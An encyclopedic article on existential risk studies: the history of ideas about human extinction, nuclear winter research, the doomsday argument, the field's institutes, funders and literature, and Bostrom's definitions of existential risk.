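# Existential risk studies: how the field frames global catastrophe and how far it has reached into policy

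## How human extinction became a scientific question

Existential risk studies is a small academic field that treats human extinction and comparable catastrophes as one class of problem. Its researchers come from philosophy, the natural sciences and public policy, and they study asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The field emerged in the early 2000s, and its best-known centres developed at Oxford and Cambridge.

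A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risks are roughly the global catastrophic risks from which humanity could not recover. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if nobody survived or if the survivors' descendants could never rebuild.

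Stories about the end of the world are as old as writing, but very few of them end in extinction. Instead, a couple survives the flood, souls live on elsewhere, or the cosmos starts over. The idea that humans might die out for good through ordinary physical causes, while the rest of the universe continues, is only two or three centuries old.

### Four obstacles

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by a Cambridge researcher and a sharp critic of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) give four reasons why people were so late to consider human extinction. Naturalists mostly denied that any species could die out. Educated Europeans saw humans as separate from nature, so they did not think the fate of animals had any bearing on their own. Religion provided the accepted account of how the world would end, and scientists knew of nothing that could kill everyone.

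The belief that species could not go extinct dated back to antiquity. The intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan (2020) points out in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing but still expected time to replenish every loss. Medieval scholars took fossils for jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like animals. When the naturalist John Ray saw that many fossils matched no known creature, he supposed that the creatures still lived in some unexplored region, according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier later showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Ray's explanation was hard to defend for animals that large, because a living mastodon would be difficult to overlook. By 1800 Cuvier had identified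 23 extinct species.

The belief that humans were separate from nature lasted longer. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) put humans into the same history as every other organism, and in 1863 William King proposed that the bones from the Neander valley came from an extinct species of the genus *Homo*. These ideas prompted little worry about human extinction. Moynihan argues that early evolutionary theory came with a strong belief in progress, so Victorians worried more that the species would degenerate than that it would disappear.

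Christian doctrine had ruled out human extinction for two reasons, which the philosopher Émile Torres sets out in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023). If every person has an immortal soul, humanity as a whole must be immortal too. And God's plan requires humans to exist for the final judgement. This way of thinking lost influence among the educated classes during the nineteenth century and among the wider public from the 1960s.

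Comets were the early candidate for a mechanism that could cause human extinction. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the likelihood of a collision with a comet whose orbit crosses the Earth's, and in 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace observed that a low probability of collision accumulates over long periods. But from the 1830s scientists turned against sudden catastrophes as explanations, and fears of comets lost credibility. They were replaced by a slower but certain threat. Physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s, and it implied that the Sun would burn out and the universe would run down to a lifeless equilibrium, the "heat death". Estimates at the time put this tens of millions of years away.

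Fiction writers imagined the end of humanity before Darwin's theory of evolution and the second law of thermodynamics. In Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805), humanity dwindles through infertility. Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) describes a lifeless Earth, and was probably influenced by the eruption of Mount Tambora the year before, whose dust dimmed the sky. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), everyone but the narrator dies, mainly from plague, while the rest of nature survives. Moynihan considers nature's survival the real novelty, because it separates the end of humanity from the end of the world.

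In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the traveller goes 30 million years ahead and finds a cold, nearly dead Earth under a failing Sun. In an 1897 essay, "The Extinction of Man", Wells blamed human egotism for making "the bare idea" of human extinction seem "incredible". Scientists read Wells's fiction. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to scientific work on the far future, names the physicist J. D. Bernal among those whose imagination Wells and the novelist Olaf Stapledon captured.

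### Nuclear weapons

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy from their fusion would then heat the air next to it, spreading the reaction around the planet. Beard and Bronson (2023) write in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that the scientists quickly dismissed the concern, while Moynihan writes that they later wanted more research to be sure.

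In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out a calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses always exceeded the gains, so any reaction would die out. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report came after the first bombs had exploded, but the calculation was probably the first time anyone had used physics to work out whether something they were about to do would end life on Earth.

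Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to educate the public about what they had helped to make. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of them, drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The clock was only a design until 1949, when the editor responded to the first Soviet nuclear test by moving the hands to three minutes. They stood at two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had exploded thermonuclear weapons, and at 17 minutes in 1991, the furthest from midnight they have been.

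The Doomsday Clock currently stands at 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the setting on 27 January 2026 as the closest ever, and UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reported that the clock had moved four seconds closer. The Bulletin's reasons included a renewed arms race, the approaching expiry of New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons), record levels of carbon dioxide, the military use of AI, and the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules. A board of experts agrees the setting each year, and the minutes do not correspond to probabilities. The settings of 1953 and 2026 also can't be compared very literally, because the earlier one reflected alarm about a single technology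 and the later one covers at least four kinds of threat.

In Salon, Torres argues that for about a decade after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most people saw atomic bombs as more powerful versions of existing weapons, able to wreck a civilisation but not to wipe out the species. Fallout changed that view. The geneticist Hermann Muller had shown that radiation causes mutations. Then in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, Castle Bravo, exploded with 2.5 times the expected force, and monitors detected its radioactive debris in North America, India, Europe and Australia. On 23 December that year, the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned some eight million radio listeners of "universal death".

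The following year Russell, Albert Einstein, Muller and other scientists signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which warned that fighting with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories hedged deliberately. They admitted that nobody knew how far the radioactive particles would spread, and they relied on the agreement of "the best authorities" rather than a calculation of how many people would die.

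The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began in 1957. The conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and Beard and Bronson credit them with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. After Pugwash began, physicians built their own movement against nuclear war.

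Atmospheric scientists identified a second way for nuclear weapons to kill on a global scale. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke forest fires would produce after a nuclear war. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a fuller calculation in *Science* and called the result "nuclear winter". Explosions over cities start large fires that lift soot high into the atmosphere, where it absorbs sunlight before the light reaches the ground. For wars of several thousand megatons, the group calculated that daylight would fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons dropped on major cities could bring months of frost in summer. In the same issue Paul Ehrlich and colleagues considered the effects on living things and wrote that they could not exclude the extinction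 of *Homo sapiens*.

The model behind the temperature figures was crude. It represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds or an ocean, so it left out the heat that oceans store and winds carry over land. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used three-dimensional models and found much milder cooling. In 1986 they concluded that the most apocalyptic version of nuclear winter had become extremely improbable, and people began to talk of a "nuclear autumn".

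Later work moved partway back toward the earlier predictions of severe cooling. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a modern climate model with 150 million tonnes of smoke. The average global temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and was still about 4 °C lower after ten years, because sunlight heats the soot and lifts it above the height at which rain could wash it out. The main uncertainty is now how much soot would get there. In 2018 a Los Alamos group under Jon Reisner simulated the fires of a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach that height, which other modellers dispute. Using the larger smoke estimates, Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. That would be an unprecedented global catastrophe, but whether it would also be an existential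 one depends on how the survivors fared, which a climate model can't predict.

Scientists had meanwhile begun to take natural catastrophes seriously again. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, based on a thin layer of iridium found at sites around the world. Many palaeontologists scoffed until researchers identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico about ten years later. By 1993 the NASA scientist David Morrison was writing that a comet impact might cause human extinction, and during that decade NASA took on the task of tracking objects that come near the Earth.

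### Moynihan and Torres on the timing

Moynihan and Torres have each written a long history of the idea of human extinction. Both insist that extinction is different from a religious apocalypse, and both argue that the scientific preference for slow or local causes held back thinking about natural catastrophes until 1980. But they disagree about what made the idea of extinction possible.

Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) argues that for most of history people could not conceive of human extinction because they assumed that the universe preserves whatever is good in it. Even after Copernicus, when astronomers accepted that whole planets could perish, they assumed that other planets were inhabited and that nothing of value would be lost. Extinction could look like a permanent loss only after Enlightenment thinkers stopped reading a moral order into nature. *Existential risk and human extinction*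 (Moynihan, 2020) explains how three new sciences gave the idea its content: geology revealed the Earth's violent past, demography treated humanity as a single population that could shrink to nothing, and probability theory gave people a way to reason about events that had never happened. Moynihan dates the worry about natural extinction to around 1750 in Futures Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, and regards the whole development as one of humanity's great intellectual achievements.

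Torres describes the history of the idea of human extinction as a series of shocks, and calls their cumulative effect trauma. Ancient thinkers such as Xenophanes believed that floods repeatedly wipe out humanity but that it always returns, which Torres calls extinction in the weak sense. The idea of extinction in the strong sense, with no return, required both the decline of religion and a threat that scientists accepted. In Torres's account, both arrived in the 1850s. Further shocks came with the Castle Bravo nuclear test and the discovery that asteroids cause mass extinctions. The latest is the suspicion that this century will be more dangerous than the last.

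The evidence favours Moynihan on when anyone first had the idea of human extinction. In the 1770s the Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, the human species would disappear irreversibly. That is extinction in the strong sense, some eighty years before Torres's date. Shelley's novel is also too early for Torres's scheme. But Torres has the better account of when large numbers of people came to believe it. Moynihan himself describes 1800 to 1950 as a period when many accepted extinction as plausible without finding it pressing. A fair part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to date an idea from when a few philosophers can state it or from when it frightens the public.

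Torres and Moynihan's disagreement over heat death is harder to resolve. Torres treats the idea as one of the great ruptures in Western thought, and Moynihan as a gloomy notion too remote to matter much. Writing from the period supports either reading. Russell wrote of all human labour ending in the "death of the solar system", but nobody campaigned about it, whereas people were campaigning about hydrogen bombs within a year of the Castle Bravo test.

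Tyler Harper, a scholar of environmental studies, thinks that Moynihan's history leaves out eugenics. In *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper (2021) observes that the word does not occur once in the 424 pages of *X-Risk*, although many of the British intellectuals who worried about the survival of the species between the wars were eugenicists. J. B. S. Haldane, whom Moynihan credits along with Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of ideas about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, imagined in 1923 that growing embryos outside the womb would save civilisation from the fertility of "less desirable" people. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley predicted that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself. These views don't change the dates in Moynihan's history, but they make it harder to present that history as steady, reasoned progress towards a truth, since these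 writers linked the question of whether humanity would survive to the question of who ought to have children. Beard and Torres find the same mixture in William Vogt's and Fairfield Osborn's post-war warnings about soil and population. Harper explicitly declines to call today's researchers villains, and asks only that they acknowledge this ancestry.

### The first surveys of several threats

By the 1970s, scientists had raised many specific fears. Rachel Carson had written about pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had speculated that a machine able to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion". Different experts studied each fear, and they had little reason to share their work with each other.

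Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for science fiction, wrote the first non-fiction book to cover the whole range of possible disasters, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). It sorts them into five classes by what they destroy: the universe, the Sun, the Earth's capacity to support life, the human species, or civilisation alone. Humans survive disasters in the last class, so researchers would now call these global catastrophes, and would call them existential only under wider definitions of the term.

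The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed threats from war and disease to physics experiments, but it owes much of its fame to its treatment of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. The argument uses a person's place in the order of human births to estimate how many births are still to come. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the total who will ever live is either 200 billion (a short future) or 200 trillion (a long one). If a person is equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, the chance of being the 100-billionth is one in 200 billion if the future is short and one in 200 trillion if it is long. The short future makes that birth rank a thousand times as likely. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor, so someone who began by giving the short future a 1 per cent chance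 should end up at about 91 per cent.

The doomsday argument's arithmetic is sound, but critics question its premise that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from a list that includes people who don't exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom entered the debate in 1999 with an article in *Mind*, "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking". Derek Parfit had already given philosophers a reason to care whether humanity goes extinct, arguing in 1984 that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of nearly everyone. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk".

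A year later the Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*. For most of history, Rees wrote, the worst disasters had come from nature and disease, but people had caused the greatest catastrophes of the twentieth century. Rees then discussed how people might cause the next ones, including through laboratory accidents, bioterrorism and particle collider experiments. The collider experiments raised Teller's problem again. Rees also asked who gets to decide whether an experiment goes ahead when it has a tiny chance of destroying the planet, a question the physicists of 1942 had settled among themselves.

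## The institutes, the funders and the literature

By 2003 Bostrom and Rees had both written about the full range of threats to humanity, but neither had an institute for this work. Bostrom founded one at Oxford in 2005, and Rees helped to found another at Cambridge in 2012. Three more organisations started within a few years of the Cambridge one, and much of the money came from people who had grown rich in technology. The literature grew with the institutes, from about ten papers a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

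### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three "waves", or research paradigms, each a set of concepts and practices that a group of researchers shares. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define the key terms, what values motivate their work, how they classify risks and which methods they use.

The first wave begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom and several early colleagues were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond present biological limits. They also drew on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better. On these views, extinction is bad mainly because a vast and technologically transformed future would be lost. Enthusiasts for new technology were among the first to worry about it because the inventions that might bring about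 that future, such as advanced AI, could also prevent it.

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took shape after 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charity. The movement first focused on global poverty, but some members reasoned that most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet. They adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Effective altruists chose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was. Because so few people worked on AI safety, it rated well even among those who did not think AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

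In the third wave, researchers joined the field from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy. They pay more attention to how failures spread through connected systems, and many of them reject the aim of maximising future value. Beard and Torres give as an early example a 2014 paper by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh, which combined the idea of existential risk with that of planetary boundaries, the limits within which people can safely disturb the Earth's natural systems.

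| | First wave (from 2002) | Second wave (from about 2009) | Third wave (from about 2014) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of existential risk | Loss of humanity's potential | Loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value (each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then summed) | Looser; many just name the outcome, such as extinction or collapse |
| Values | Transhumanism, total utilitarianism | Longtermism | No single ethic |
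| Classification | By outcome and by initial cause | Mostly by priority for extra work | By which systems fail and how the failure spreads |
| Methods | Tracing a chain from one cause to disaster; the doomsday argument | Expected-value calculations, expert surveys, simple models | Horizon scans, expert workshops, systems analysis |

The boundaries between the waves are less sharp than they look in a table, as Beard and Torres admit. They do not claim that the waves are social groups, or that any wave replaced the one before. Many researchers have worked in more than one wave without feeling that they had changed their minds. In 2020, when their history ends, longtermist effective altruists were still a large part of the field and "maybe a significant majority". Beard and Torres also place themselves squarely in the third wave, which is a reason to be a little wary of their account of the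 field maturing towards their own position.

Other researchers at Cambridge number the waves differently. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN disaster risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) summarise the scheme but put Bostrom in the second wave. They seem to count the worried nuclear scientists of the 1940s and 1950s as the first, whereas Beard and Torres treat those scientists as prehistory.

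### The institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute began with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that Bostrom won a small part of it, enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, who did not have to teach. At first they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement and much less on extinction. That had begun to change by 2008, when Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which brought the term into wide use. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI, then made the institute famous.

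The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had three founders: Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Beard and Torres date it to 2012, but Sundaram and Mani, who work there, say 2011. Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, in 2011. The Global Challenges Foundation followed in Sweden in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014.

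Nearly all of this happened in a few rich countries. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, although their appendix lists a graduate school of "human survivability" at Kyoto University and a centre for philosophy and the future of humanity at Peking University. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a newer think tank, works from a Latin American perspective.

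Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute grew until 2020, when its parent body, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in a final report quoted by the Oxford Times. Oxford has explained much less. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. According to Bostrom, the reason it gave privately was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

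Most of the detail therefore comes from one side. Sandberg concedes in the report's abstract that the account is neither unbiased nor complete (reproduced in Pablo, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). But some of the criticism of the institute comes from former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of Outlook and by travelling without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he described Bostrom as a poor delegator who put research ahead of relations with the university.

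The institute and the faculty were also mismatched at a deeper level. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world. The institute, most of whose staff were not philosophers, had also outgrown the faculty that housed it.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list that claimed Black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. Oxford suspended and investigated him, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university denied any link between the email and the institute's closure. The timing partly supports this, since the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came to light. The email may still have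 made the institute harder to save, because Bostrom could not act as director for seven months while colleagues looked for another home for it.

Hostility to the subject probably isn't the full explanation either. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, worked on similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style and was still running when Ough wrote in late 2024.

Of the five organisations, only the Oxford institute is known to have closed. The Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute are still operating in 2026. Several of the Oxford institute's projects continued after it closed, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had become a separate organisation.

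### The money

The Oxford institute's early funding included Martin's gift, European Union money for a project on cognitive enhancement, and money from the reinsurer Amlin that required it to do research related to insurance. In 2015 Elon Musk gave £1 million for research on AI, according to the student newspaper Cherwell.

Open Philanthropy then became the largest donor by a wide margin. The grant-maker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By July 2022 it had given the institute more than $20 million, according to *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The entry also lists nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up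 to about £13.4 million, a large part of which depended on the institute hiring successfully, so the freeze of 2020 presumably deprived the institute of money as well as staff.

Beard and Torres consider the resources that effective altruism brought to the field perhaps its most significant contribution. These resources supported the Oxford institute, helped to found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, and reached policy organisations that existed for other reasons, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Beard and Torres add that researchers may have held back criticism of effective altruism for fear of losing funds.

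For a few months in 2022, the field seemed likely to gain a second donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up a Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million by September, much of it to longtermist causes. Ough describes staff at the Oxford institute and its neighbours travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated. FTX collapsed later that year, when it emerged that customers' money was missing, and the fund's staff resigned. The field had barely begun to rely on the fund, and the damage to effective altruism's reputation lasted longer than the loss of funding.

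It's hard to measure how concentrated funding is now, because nobody seems to publish accounts for the field as a whole, but the same few donors recur. Coefficient Giving remains the dominant grant-maker, and Tallinn has backed several of the institutes. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that it sold for more than $600 million. Public and traditional academic funders also contribute. The European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust both supported work at Oxford, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the project behind Beard and Torres's history. But if one or two donors changed their minds, this field would suffer far more than climate science, which governments pay for.

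### Counting the papers

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to map the literature. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and several of its authors work at institutes it covers. In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents with "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, the abstract or, where the catalogue had it, the full text.

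They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less the more often other documents cite it. Two papers that both cite an obscure study of crop failure are therefore linked more strongly than two that both cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which a great many documents cite.

About half the documents dropped out at this stage, mostly because they shared few references with the others. Software grouped the rest into clusters, and the researchers read titles and abstracts to discard clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, global resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning and risk, and emerging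 biotechnologies.

The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, doubling roughly every three years and four months. Some of those documents mention the terms only in passing, but a separate bibliography in which researchers tagged the relevant papers by hand shows the same trend.

The number of documents dipped in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased that year while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, so Jehn and colleagues suggest that people in the field turned to COVID-19, some of them outside academia. That fits the case of Jan Kulveit of the Oxford institute, who led a project that year to forecast the spread of the virus.

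About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, and climate change is a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, which is surprising because the field grew out of fear of nuclear weapons. Nuclear war researchers had been studying the subject for decades before anyone spoke of existential risk, and they mostly cite each other.

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 per cent of the publications. About 75 per cent of authors are men, rising to 85 per cent in the food security cluster, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. The gender figures come from software that infers gender from first names, which is unreliable for individuals but good enough for totals. Baum and David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, have published the most. In the foundations and food security clusters, a small group writes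 most of the papers.

The clusters also allow a rough test of the three waves. If the waves were separate schools, they should rely on different literatures, but to a large extent they don't. Bostrom's 2002 paper is in the same foundations cluster as Baum and Handoh's, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is grouped with research on food security. Transhumanism has its own cluster, but much of it concerns whether drugs or genetic changes could make people morally better. These groupings fit Beard and Torres's caveats rather better than their division into waves. The test is not conclusive, because people also cite work they disagree with.

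Sundaram and Mani ran simpler searches and found far fewer documents. Up to 2024, the commercial database Scopus held 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Web of Science, another commercial database, held 244 and 76. The two Scopus searches returned at most 586 distinct documents, about a sixth of the OpenAlex total. Much of the gap probably comes from the search method, since a standard Scopus search does not cover the full text. The Scopus results match those from OpenAlex on the more important patterns, with a steep rise from around 2010 and 64.8 per cent of documents having authors in the United States or Britain. Only 1.1 per cent of the Scopus documents have authors in Africa.

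All these counts include papers that use "existential risk" loosely, for example about the survival of an industry, and leave out relevant research that never uses either term. For this reason, Jehn and colleagues' data omits Jehn's own paper on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, as well as Xia and colleagues' study of famine after nuclear war. The most technical work on AI risk often appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and a 2022 survey of that research found that only a small fraction of it had gone through ordinary academic channels. Sundaram and Mani also mention privately circulated Google Docs, which databases do not cover.

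### A field without a journal

Jehn and colleagues conclude that the subject is now "firmly established as a research field". That seems right, if a field means a group of people who work on a common problem and read some of the same work. All ten clusters share some references, and most link back to the early definitions. Stanford and Cambridge host recurring conferences.

Existential risk studies can hardly be called a discipline. Hardly any university teaches it as a separate subject, and its researchers share no method; their work ranges from the doomsday argument to climate models. In most clusters of the literature, papers raise existential risk as a discussion point but are mainly about something else. The main exception is the food security cluster, whose founders took their question directly from the early work on existential risk. The literature amounts to 150 papers a year, few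 enough for one busy journal to publish, and many of them mention the subject only briefly.

Existential risk studies has no journal of its own, although peace research and disaster studies, which also formed around a problem, have had theirs for decades. The field's most cited works are largely books. *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of the papers, and the next most prominent works are *Global Catastrophic Risks*, *The Precipice* and Bostrom's 2002 article, which appeared in a journal that transhumanists had started. Books and forum posts reach readers quickly, and a forum post can attract expert criticism within hours. But neither has to satisfy a referee, and a scholar searching the usual databases is unlikely to find the posts.

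Jehn and colleagues would like the field to have a free, open-access journal, but they acknowledge that it may be too small to fill one and that a paper on volcanic winters may do more good in a journal volcanologists read. For now, general papers on existential risk tend to go to *Futures*, and those on AI to *AI & Society*.

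## What counts as an existential or a global catastrophic risk

Researchers define existential risk in different ways. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) lists five types of definition that Torres had distinguished by 2019. Some cover only extinction. Others add the collapse of civilisation, a permanent loss of humanity's potential, a large loss of expected value, or a disaster that severely harms every later generation. The differences matter most for disasters that people would survive. Most of these definitions would count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, but none would count the Black Death.

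An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the risk of that event. The research group Convergence Analysis points out in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* that people often overlook this distinction and the one between existential catastrophe and extinction.

### Bostrom's definitions

In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorted risks by how many people they threaten (scope) and how badly each person would suffer (intensity). Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity could be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal harm kills them or cripples their lives for good. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones, which threaten to wipe out intelligent life that originated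 on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Much depends on the word "permanently". A Nazi-style Reich that ruled for ten years would count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom described even the worst plagues and wars of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", the phrase that gave Beard and Torres the title of their history. Whether something counts as an existential risk also depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom counted the first atomic test because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, although it could not in fact have done so.

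Bostrom then divided existential catastrophes into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom's examples include an engineered virus, an asteroid and a badly programmed superintelligence.
- In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman, meaning that they never gain abilities far beyond those of present humans. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal and oil it would need to rebuild, or a world government might stop technological progress.
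- In a shriek, a posthuman world arrives but contains only a sliver of what would have been possible and desirable. One group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own tastes on everyone.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value, for instance because evolution favours colonists who spend all their resources on sending out more colonists.

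Three of the four classes mention posthumanity, so a transhumanist idea of a good future is part of the classification. Bostrom saw some of the difficulty this creates but left it open. Nobody can tell whether a future is a shriek without deciding what is desirable, and that decision can have strange results. If a desirable future must include the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of those people would have died first.

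The grid changed twice. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) describes the 2008 version, in which an existential risk has to affect the people now alive and every generation that could ever exist. Most researchers now cite the version Bostrom published in 2013. Its scope runs from personal, local and global harms to trans-generational ones, which last for many generations, and pan-generational ones, which affect all or nearly all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and possibly to "hellish". An existential catastrophe is pan-generational and at least crushing. Global catastrophic risks take up a larger block of the grid, and Sundaram and Mani note that Bostrom placed ageing among them. Grouping ageing with pandemics seems odd unless one shares the transhumanist hope of abolishing it.

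Bostrom also reworded the definition in 2013. An existential risk was now one that threatened the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He replaced posthumanity as the yardstick with "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that any civilisation could achieve. The new term sounds less transhumanist, but permanently stopping well short of that maximum would still count as an existential catastrophe, classed as "permanent stagnation".

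### Expected value or potential

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested the existing definitions on two imaginary dictatorships. In one, a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow takes over the Earth, and thousands of years later a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage happened when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition correctly identifies the takeover as the catastrophe.

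The second dictatorship leaves a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this regime counts as an existential catastrophe, and that either answer is awkward. People would have the same reasons to prevent it as the inescapable one, so it seems wrong to leave it out. But if humanity did escape, the loss would turn out not to have been permanent. They therefore proposed defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world.

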